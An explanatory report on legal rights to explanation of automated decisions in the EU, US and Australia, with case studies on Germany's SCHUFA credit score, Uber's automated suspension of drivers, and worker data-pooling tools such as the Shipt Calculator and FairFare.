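Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that these methods do not serve the law's purpose. The person who asks for an explanation and the company that gives it usually have opposing interests. Different methods, or different settings of one method, can explain the same decision differently, and there is often no way to tell which explanation is right, so the company can choose the one that suits it. They conclude that the law could often achieve its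 aims better by other means.

The argument is strong for complicated models that only the company can examine, but weaker for the many credit scores that just add up points, because the company can describe those exactly. Some post-hoc explanations describe a simpler model that only approximates the real one, so they may not meet the requirement to explain what the company "actually applied". The ruling does not discuss such explanations, so courts will have to decide whether they are adequate.

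Explaining a decision also does not justify it. If CK learned that her address had lowered her score, she would know a cause of the refusal, but not whether people at her address pay less reliably, whether the firm had tested this, or whether it was fair to hold it against her. The explanation would help her start to contest the decision, but she would need to argue these points, and the company holds the evidence.

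### What people do with explanations

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether explanations help people understand a decision. They showed 127 volunteers a simple system's judgments of whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, then asked them to predict its decisions in other cases. Volunteers who had seen counterfactuals ("if she had drunk less, she would have been under the limit") predicted better than those given no explanation, but no better than those given an ordinary statement of the cause. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more.

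That is a little worrying for anyone who has to contest a decision, because a company would have a reason to choose the kind of explanation people find satisfying, even if it teaches them nothing extra.

The Court's doubts about formulas also have some experimental support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model, in experiments with 3,800 participants. Those who could see how the model weighted a few features were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see any model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants had no stake in the prices, though, and someone who has just been refused a contract may look more carefully.

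Other studies have asked whether explanations make decisions seem fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, described automated decisions on matters such as loans and insurance and explained them in different styles. The style affected how fair the decisions seemed mainly when the same person could compare several, and a refused customer normally sees only one.

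In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge an imagined loan decision, and separated the effect of an explanation from that of a chance to contest the decision. An explanation made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. The different effects of explanation and contestation fit the Court's view that people need an explanation in order to use their other rights.

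These experiments measured people's predictions and opinions about made-up cases. They do not show whether people who receive an explanation contest real decisions more often or more successfully.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, contains its own right to an explanation. Article 86 covers people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that assesses people's credit or screens job applicants. The organisation must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

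Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone, while Article 86 also applies when a person decides on the basis of the software's output. In CK's case, Article 86 would have put the duty to explain on the phone company rather than the credit firm. A person can use Article 86 only if she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where no other EU law already gives her the same right.

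It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to credit scores. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act in response to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (FPF, 2026), the amendment keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with dates of their own.

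Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, not in the chapter that sets the duties for high-risk systems. Someone refused credit today can therefore argue that the article has been in force since August, but the lender can argue that no credit system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules start to apply. For now, the applicant has a stronger claim under Article 15 of the GDPR, if software alone made the decision.

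### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR, in a separate part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. The proposal would have replaced a person's right not to face an automated decision with a list of cases in which companies may make one. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on such decisions and make it easier for companies to use them.

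The Council, which represents the member states, did not want to go that far. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text dropped the redesign of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, also keeps the article as a right of the individual. But it adopts one of the Commission's proposals on the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract, under which an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

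This would matter in a case like CK's. A phone company could have an employee review a doubtful application for a €10 contract, so a regulator can now ask why the company needs software to decide. Under the draft, the company would no longer lose the argument merely because a human could make the decision, but it would have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods. People would keep the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

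The June draft does not amend Article 15, but it affects who can use it. Companies may already refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to add requests by people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council's draft instead refers to an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate, such as when a person offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The Commission's wording would have given companies more room to object to a request from someone like CK, who wanted a phone contract, even though the Court regards contesting a decision as the main reason for the right to an explanation.

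The Commission had also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have excluded some records stored under pseudonyms from access requests. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition.

The member states settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. A joint draft from two of its committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Once the Parliament has agreed its position, the two sides will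 have to negotiate a common text, and Article 22 stays as it is until they do.

### Notices in the United States and Australia

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her, even if she doesn't ask, and must either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. If it used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

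The applicant with an income of €3,000 and one missed payment might read "income insufficient" and "late payments" in such a notice. She would learn both reasons and how to get the data behind them, but not how much more she needed to earn, because the lender does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against her. The American notice is therefore better than a single counterfactual for finding a mistake, but worse for deciding what to change. The requirement also applies whether software or a person made the decision, so nobody has to argue about how much of it was automatic.

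California has added rules on automated decision technology, meaning software that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. From January 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must tell people beforehand. In many cases people can opt out. As in Europe, they must ask to get an explanation of their own case, which covers the logic used and the result it produced for them. The state's privacy law leaves out much of the data that federal credit and banking laws cover, so a person refused a loan may still depend mostly on the federal notice.

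Australia chose a much lighter duty, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use for decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty covers programs that decide alone or contribute substantially and directly to a human's decision. It does not entitle anyone to an explanation of their own case. If she thought to read the lender's policy, an Australian Marta could learn that its software uses purchase records to assess credit, but not that her shopping hours had counted against her.

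### New York's notices that few employers posted

New York City tried to make employers publish information about hiring software through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers tools that score or rank candidates and largely replace human judgment. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it.

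Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job seekers and search for this information from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered, and can publish nothing if they decide it does not. An outsider cannot distinguish an employer that uses no such tool from one that uses a tool and ignores the law. Nearly all of the published audits reported results above a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, which may mean that employers with worse results chose not to publish.

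The city could have looked more closely than the students. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

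## Germany's SCHUFA credit score: reconstructing and publishing a formula

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had stronger grounds for secrecy than New York's employers, because Germany's highest civil court treated its formula as a trade secret. In 2018, campaigners tried to work out the formula from credit records that people had donated. In 2026, SCHUFA published the points used to calculate a new score.

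### What SCHUFA holds and who buys its scores

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Banks, phone companies and shops tell SCHUFA about people's current accounts, credit cards, loans, phone contracts and unpaid bills, and can buy a score that estimates how reliably a customer will pay. Many landlords look at scores too. A person's income and job do not affect the score, according to Expatica, a website for people who move abroad.

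People with low scores can be refused a loan, a flat or a phone contract. A less visible effect is that some online shops require customers with low scores to pay in advance, as happened to Marta when she tried to buy her washing machine.

In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA could keep its formula, the weights and the make-up of its comparison groups secret. According to the law lecturer Blasek (2025), a bank could then tell a customer that her score was too low but could not explain the score. SCHUFA could have explained it but declined, taking the position that the bank had made the decision.

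### What donated records could show

Everyone in Germany can get a free copy of their own SCHUFA record. In February 2018, AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, which campaigns for open data, started OpenSCHUFA and asked people to request their copy and donate it. SCHUFA sent the copies on paper, so donors had to scan or photograph them. More than 2,000 people did, and journalists at the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* analysed the records.

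SCHUFA sold several versions of its score at the same time, and the journalists found that one person's creditworthiness could vary a lot between them. They also found people with poor scores whose records contained no missed payments. Both findings hold regardless of who donated their records, because a single record is enough to prove that such cases exist.

The sample could not show how common they were. Suppose that 2,000 out of 100,000 people have a poor score for no visible reason. If 5% of them are annoyed enough to donate, that makes 100 records. If 0.5% of the other 98,000 donate, that makes 490. Unexplained poor scores would then make up 17% of the donated records, although only 2% of the population has one. (These figures are invented, but people with a grievance do have more reason to scan their post for a campaign.)

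The campaign did not recover the formula either. The old scores drew on about 250 pieces of data, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA. With 2,000 records, that leaves about eight records for each weight to be estimated. The records also did not show whether the donors later missed payments, so nobody could use them to test whether a low score was justified.

### The 2023 ruling: whose decision is it?

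The EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scoring on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender makes the final decision but usually does not know how the score was calculated, and so could explain little. Under the ruling, people can ask the agency, which does know. The agency may also calculate such a score only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

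Whether the ruling applies depends on what the lender did with the score, and German courts disagreed about who has to prove that. In April 2025, the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a client who pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Three months later, the appeal court OLG München (2025) required the person scored to show concretely that a company's decision in her case had rested at least largely on the score. The appeal court OLG Bamberg read the ruling more narrowly still in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), holding that Article 22 does not apply if a third party makes its own responsible decision in between.

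The Federal Court of Justice took up the question in October 2026. It set aside the judgments in four cases and sent them back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), people can demand details of the calculation if a company's decision depended decisively on the score. The article's headline called the outcome a win for the data collectors.

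That condition is hard for a customer to meet. The consumer federation vzbv (2025) received 61 reports from people whom banks had refused credit, and 46 mentioned no reason for the refusal. People who complain to a consumer body are not typical, but a customer who doesn't know why the bank refused her can hardly prove that her score was the reason. The Munich court's approach would therefore bring back much of the old dead end.

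### Twelve criteria that add up

SCHUFA had planned to launch its new score in late 2025 but waited until more companies had switched to it. The lawyer Huertas confirms in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the score launched on 17 March 2026. It ranges from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. People can see their score and the points for each criterion in a free SCHUFA account or through bonify, a partner app.

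Marta could therefore work out her own score. In the table, she has had her bank account for twelve years, has no credit card, moved house five months ago and has never missed a payment. Two shops checked her credit during the past year.

| Criterion | Range of points | Full points for | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | No default | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
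| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one | 71 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | 20 years | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years | 24 (no card) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years | 49 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Check reported | 38 |
| Five other criteria, mostly about loans | 0–237 | – | 190 (assumed) |
| Total | 100–999 | | 753 |

With one credit check from a shop instead of two, Marta would have 99 points on that line instead of 71. Her total would be 781, enough for the top band, which starts at 776 points according to Expatica.

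She can also work out how a choice would change her score. If she took out her first credit card, she would lose the 24 points for having none, and the application would cut the 117 points to 82. Her score would drop by 59 points to 694. After a year, the application would no longer count and the card would be worth 23 points, so she would be one point below where she started. After five years, the card would be worth 59 points, and she would be 35 points above where she started if nothing else had changed.

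A counterfactual explanation covers one possible change, while the points table covers every change that could affect the score, and Marta can read it without sending a request or winning a lawsuit. If SCHUFA has the wrong date for her move, she can see the mistake and how many points she loses because of it. She can check the addition, but not whether people who have just moved really pay less reliably, because she doesn't have SCHUFA's statistics.

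### What banks can still see and customers cannot

SCHUFA's new score will replace six industry scores by the end of 2028. Until then, a refused customer may look up a score that the company never used. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score, but it reported that about a quarter of the clients for its industry scores had switched to the new one. It expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026.

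Some scores will stay hidden after that. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises September 2026 reports by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that SCHUFA had been selling a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Banks request this score about 300 times a week. Some large clients can also get extra information from a pool of 40 criteria, such as the number of loans a person has. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score.

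*Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a trade press commentary in IT Finanzmagazin, points out that a bank would be foolish to judge a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 loan. That is a good reason for a separate mortgage score, but not for keeping it secret, since SCHUFA publishes the criteria and points behind its standard score and can still sell it.

Even a complete set of published scores would not explain why a lender refused a particular applicant. Each lender sets its own minimum score and may also consider the applicant's income or its own records. Marta's lender marked her down for shopping at night, which is not among SCHUFA's twelve criteria. She could have learned from the table that her SCHUFA score was not the reason for the refusal, but she would still have had to ask the lender for the actual reason.

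Section 37a, a new provision of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, limits the kinds of data that may go into a score and sets duties to inform people, according to the government's answers in Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). The points published for the new standard score already reveal more than that, so the law should matter more for other scores. vzbv has asked whether the law reliably covers every score that agencies sell.

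### Doubts about the criteria

People began to dispute the criteria once they could read them. vzbv collected complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of only 695. Another person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Advisers picked out these striking cases, and vzbv warns that they cannot show how often such problems occur.

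None of the twelve criteria measures savings, which explains the man's complaint. The flat matters because the score relies on a group profile. SCHUFA says its statistics show that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may well be true of the group, even if a nurse who moved for a better job is no more likely to miss payments.

A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary features of his age as risks. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, according to the finance guide Biallo, but several criteria measure how long something has lasted. A 22-year-old has been an adult for less than five years, so he can get at most 23 points for an account with an overdraft and fewer than 59 for a credit card. That leaves him at least 68 points short of the maximum, however reliably he pays. He could still reach the top band, but he has less room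 to lose points on other criteria than a 50-year-old.

Publication also doesn't guarantee that SCHUFA will correct a mistake or answer a question. One person who wanted to correct the age of his address reported that SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for. Others asked why their scores had fallen and received only general information.

### Can people game a published score?

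A common argument for keeping the formula secret is that people would otherwise try to raise their scores instead of becoming more reliable. If that happened, the score would become less accurate, and lenders would have to refuse more people or charge everyone more.

How serious a problem gaming the score is depends on the criterion. The surest way to get all 264 points for payment defaults is to pay bills on time, which is what lenders want. SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unpaid default, so this criterion matters even more than its share of the points. The age of an account or a card is hard to fake because it takes years to build up.

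Inquiries are easier to influence, and the two inquiry criteria are worth up to 216 points together. A person can wait a few months before applying for another card, or make all her applications within 28 days, which SCHUFA counts as one. If many applications are a sign that someone is short of money, spacing them out hides that sign without improving her finances. But the 28-day rule is also meant to let people compare offers without a penalty, and SCHUFA would gain little from it if nobody knew about it.

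So far, the clearest harm has been to customers. Some told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before changing provider, even when a new contract would save them money. One man who regularly compared prices complained that he lost points for switching. People who keep an expensive bank account to protect their score are also gaming the system, and their bank benefits. Keeping the formula secret would not stop this, because people would act on rumours instead, but SCHUFA could give fewer points for staying with the same provider.

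## Uber drivers and the automatic closing of their accounts

Between 2018 and 2022, an Uber driver with a low customer rating could lose his income because Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, sometimes closed them permanently. Drivers in Britain and France used their right of access to find out what Uber knew about them. The British drivers won three judgments in Amsterdam in 2023, and the French drivers' complaint led to a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026.

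### Detours, ratings and suspended accounts

Uber drivers get all their trips through an app, so they earn nothing from Uber while their accounts are suspended. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it suspended drivers it had flagged for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Either flag could be wrong even if the data were accurate. A driver might leave the shortest route because of an accident, or cancel a trip because his car has broken down.

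| Reason | Effect on the account | The regulator's finding | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary suspension | Software decided alone | Usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent closure |
| Low ratings | Temporary suspension | Software decided alone | – |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent closure | Software decided alone | Uber never automated permanent closures |

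Uber says it closed the accounts of 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published a total.

### Six taps to a request form

In June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined later, which would make 172, although most accounts since then give the total as 171. The CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

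The drivers wanted their login times, locations and routes, and the comments that customers and Uber had made about their work. According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), they needed these records to persuade French employment tribunals that they were employees rather than independent contractors. The European Commission's 2025 proposal on abuse of the right of access could have put requests like this at risk, since the drivers wanted the data to win a labour case.

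The Dutch authority first examined how Uber handled such requests. Its decision to fine Uber €10 million, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), describes the path to the request form in the drivers' app. A driver had to open the menu, then "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and "Submit a privacy inquiry", and log in. Uber argued that an ordinary driver could find the form even though it took six taps, but the authority thought few people would look for their data under "Legal concerns". Uber ended this breach in February 2022 by adding a privacy centre to the app.

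Drivers who found the form received CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with a comma between the values. In France and the Netherlands the comma also marks decimals, so a spreadsheet program may not split the lines into columns. Uber did not explain how to fix this. It pointed out that people can analyse a CSV file more easily than a PDF. The authority accepted the format but objected to the lack of instructions.

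Uber's notes explaining the values were only in English. Uber replied that French drivers have to pass an exam that tests elementary English. The authority found that candidates could make up for a poor English score in other parts of the exam, and that elementary English was not enough to understand the notes. Uber is contesting the fine.

### What one driver's files contained

PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps and platforms, assisted the French drivers with their requests. Its founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, helped expose how Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data. In *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association says research it initiated revealed that Uber closed accounts automatically, without warning or a chance to appeal.

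Uber also offers a quick download, but it covers only the past week, according to the association's guide, *Uber*. The guide therefore recommends sending a letter, written with the Swiss company HestiaLabs, that asks by name for data Uber has been reluctant to share. It tells drivers to log out before submitting the letter, so that Uber's system sends them a dated acknowledgement with the full text of the request. It also advises them to take screenshots, because the app shows trip details that Uber's website leaves out, such as surge pricing and service charges.

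HestiaLabs built a tool for reading the files. Drivers drag the files into a web page, which processes them on the driver's own computer, as Data Track did with Google exports. One tab shows the places a driver has been, and another lists each trip with its duration, start and end.

Brave New Europe's *Uber, drivers and data* follows Guillaume, a driver in Geneva who worked for Uber from 2017 to May 2022. Five people, including an engineer, a journalist and a mathematician, helped him analyse his records. They wanted to know how far he had driven, how his earnings compared with Uber's share, and how long he had waited between trips.

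They could answer the first two questions for only one week, in July 2019, and only by combining Uber's files with screenshots that Guillaume had taken at work. He drove about 580 kilometres that week and earned 1,370 Swiss francs, while Uber kept 449 francs, about a quarter of the fares. Uber's official reply to him listed what passengers had paid but not what he had received, so it could not have answered the second question.

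Other data were missing or hard to use. Uber gave Guillaume two months of location data and two days of records showing when he was connected to the app. Uber said releasing more location data could put other people at risk, though PersonalData.IO's lawyer thought Uber had to show how. Distances were in miles, times were in several time zones, and figures for the same trip differed between files. The analysis also found that Uber had continued to collect data about Guillaume after he stopped driving.

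The records were still useful, because a court had found that Uber's drivers in Geneva were employees and the two sides were arguing over how much back pay Uber owed. But complete trip records would not have shown Guillaume how Uber chose which driver to offer a trip to or what made its software suspect fraud, and drivers had to go to court for that information.

### Three judgments in Amsterdam

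Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, and the British drivers' union ADCU supported cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected Uber's argument that drivers were abusing the right of access because they planned to pool their data. But it allowed Uber to blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. It also accepted that people at Uber had reviewed the account closures, so those drivers had no right to an explanation.

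On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Uber had told the court that a "Risk team" in Kraków investigated every suspected fraud by hand. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made the team's qualifications clear. There was also no evidence that the team had ever spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

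| Case | Drivers | What the company had to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, account closures | 4 | The data behind each closure and the logic of the decision |
| Uber, access requests | 6 | How it assigns trips and sets fares, and the profiles and tags it keeps on drivers |
| Ola, access requests | 3 | How it uses "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles |

The judgment on fares may affect the most people, because Uber's software sets a price for every trip. Uber could argue that a single price makes too little difference to a driver to count as an automated decision under Article 22. The court considered the prices together, as a series of decisions that determine what a driver can earn, and found that they affected drivers considerably.

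Uber and Ola also argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. The court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could disclose some of the information. The companies had to state the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". A company could, for example, tell a driver that cancelled trips had counted against him more than detours, without saying how many cancellations would trigger an alert. Two years later, the EU's Court of Justice also rejected blanket secrecy in the case of CK and her phone contract.

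*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) calls the judgments a partial victory. Metikoš objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, whereas Austria's data protection authority had granted one in 2020 for a partly automated decision. Under the Dutch reading, a company that gives its reviewers real authority no longer has to explain the software's output to drivers. The drivers would get a fairer decision but might know less about it. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, should cover some of these cases.

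The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The penalty had grown by €4,000 a day for 146 days. Uber had sent only more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

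Uber said in April 2023 that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers in very specific circumstances. Uber was right that the rulings did not directly bind it in its dealings with anyone else, but the regulator's case covered far more drivers.

### The fine of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the second largest under the GDPR after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had broken Article 22 by letting software alone decide to suspend or close accounts, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about this. The second breach made the first harder for drivers to challenge. Even people who know that software made a decision may not ask for a human to review it. In a survey the authority published in April, almost two in five Dutch residents were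 unaware of this right.

The decision is narrower on fraud than the 2023 judgment. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority classed the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud as automated, and both the temporary and permanent measures for low ratings. That list does not include the permanent closures for fraud, which the Kraków team had handled.

Uber's main reply, reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was that the authority had "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that the breaches have stopped. This is a reason not to order Uber to change its system, but it does not help the drivers who lost income at the time. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, citing the 126 closures for low ratings in 2021. That argument is somewhat persuasive if the fine is meant to reflect harm, but the number covers only one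 year and one kind of decision.

The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, a little under half the legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed, and is also still fighting the €10 million fine and a €290 million fine imposed in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. Both of those fines arose from the same French complaint.

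None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them, more than six years after they first complained.

### Why a driver cannot see how Uber shares out work

Even a driver's complete records show only part of how Uber matches passengers with drivers. The system collects requests for a few seconds and assigns them in a batch, so the trip a driver gets depends on where the other drivers are. The driver does not see trips that went to others or know whether another driver would have been paid more for the same trip.

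Guillaume's hours show how hard it is to find a cause in one person's data.

| Year | Driving to or with passengers | Waiting | Share of time waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 349 hours | 108 hours | 24% |
| 2019 | 915 hours | 501 hours | 35% |
| 2020 | 348 hours | 1,481 hours | 81% |
| 2021 | 152 hours | 1,334 hours | 90% |

In 2020 Guillaume drove for almost exactly as long as in 2018 but waited nearly fourteen times as long. The pandemic had cut the number of passengers. In July Uber also began to let drivers in Geneva raise or lower their own fares, and a higher fare reduced the chance of getting a trip. Guillaume thinks his rate was often too high for the algorithm. He may be right, but his records don't show how much each cause added to his waiting time, and his analysts also had to estimate how much of that time he had spent working for other companies.

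Fifty drivers could provide better evidence. If some had kept their fares low and others had raised them, comparing their waiting times in the same weeks would largely remove the effect of the pandemic, which reduced demand for all of them. The drivers would still have to allow for differences in where and when they worked.

### The Shipt Calculator

In 2020 workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, used pooled records to study a new pay model. Shipt had paid its shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so they could calculate their own pay. Under the new model, which workers called V2, Shipt based pay on the estimated effort of each order, using a formula it did not publish.

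Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with the labour organisation Coworker.org to build the Shipt Calculator, a chatbot that workers could text. A shopper sent it a screenshot of her pay for an order, and software extracted the text. Each record included the value of the order, the pay and the tip, according to MIT Media Lab's *Bargaining with the Algorithm*. Calacci and Pentland describe the tool's design and use in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*.

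The researchers could apply the old formula to the same orders, so they didn't need to work out the new one. For example, an order worth $120 would have paid $5 + 0.075 × $120 = $14 under the old formula, so a shopper who received $12.50 earned about 11% less.

An early analysis used 3,475 records from 94 workers. The final one, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, used 6,503 records from 213 workers. Both found that 41% of workers were earning less than they would have under the old model. Those workers lost an average of 11% per order, according to Noor's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*.

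Shipt had said that average pay stayed about the same. Both statements can be true, since some workers gained while others lost, and an individual shopper could not have seen this from her own pay. The 41% may be too high for Shipt's workforce as a whole because the workers, like the OpenSCHUFA donors, chose to take part.

### FairFare and the drivers' class action

FairFare, a later tool by Calacci and colleagues, applies the same approach to ride-hailing. The researchers built it with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate the take rate, the share of the passenger's payment that the company keeps. If a passenger pays $30 and the driver receives $18, the take rate is 40%. Guillaume's helpers had calculated the take rate for one driver over one week. FairFare collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months.

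Union organisers told the researchers that the data had helped them shape and pass a 2024 Colorado law requiring ride-hailing companies to disclose more about fares and pay, though other campaigning may have mattered more. The data came from 45 drivers, many of them presumably union members, who cannot represent all drivers in the state. But they averaged about 1,700 trips each, which is enough to show how much the take rate varies from trip to trip.

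In Europe, data from pooled access requests is now evidence in a lawsuit. A foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange has sued Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of people who have driven for it in seven countries since December 2020. It alleges that Uber's software unlawfully sets their pay and assigns their trips without human involvement. The consultancy Oxera used trip records that drivers had obtained from Uber to estimate the losses, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim.

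Oxera provisionally found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In Britain 66.7% earned less, losing an average of £5,337. These are one side's figures in a case that no court has decided. Unlike Shipt's shoppers, drivers have no simple old formula to apply to each trip, so the court will have to consider how much of the drop came from Uber's software and how much from other changes, such as more drivers.

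### The Platform Work Directive

The GDPR gives these rights to individuals, and each driver must use them separately before anyone can pool the results. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, places duties on platforms whether or not a driver makes an access request. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, drivers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber.

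Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, including the main parameters and their relative importance. They must also state the grounds for decisions to suspend or close an account. Workers must receive this information by their first working day and before any change that affects them. Workers' representatives are entitled to more detail about all the systems, and national authorities can also request it.

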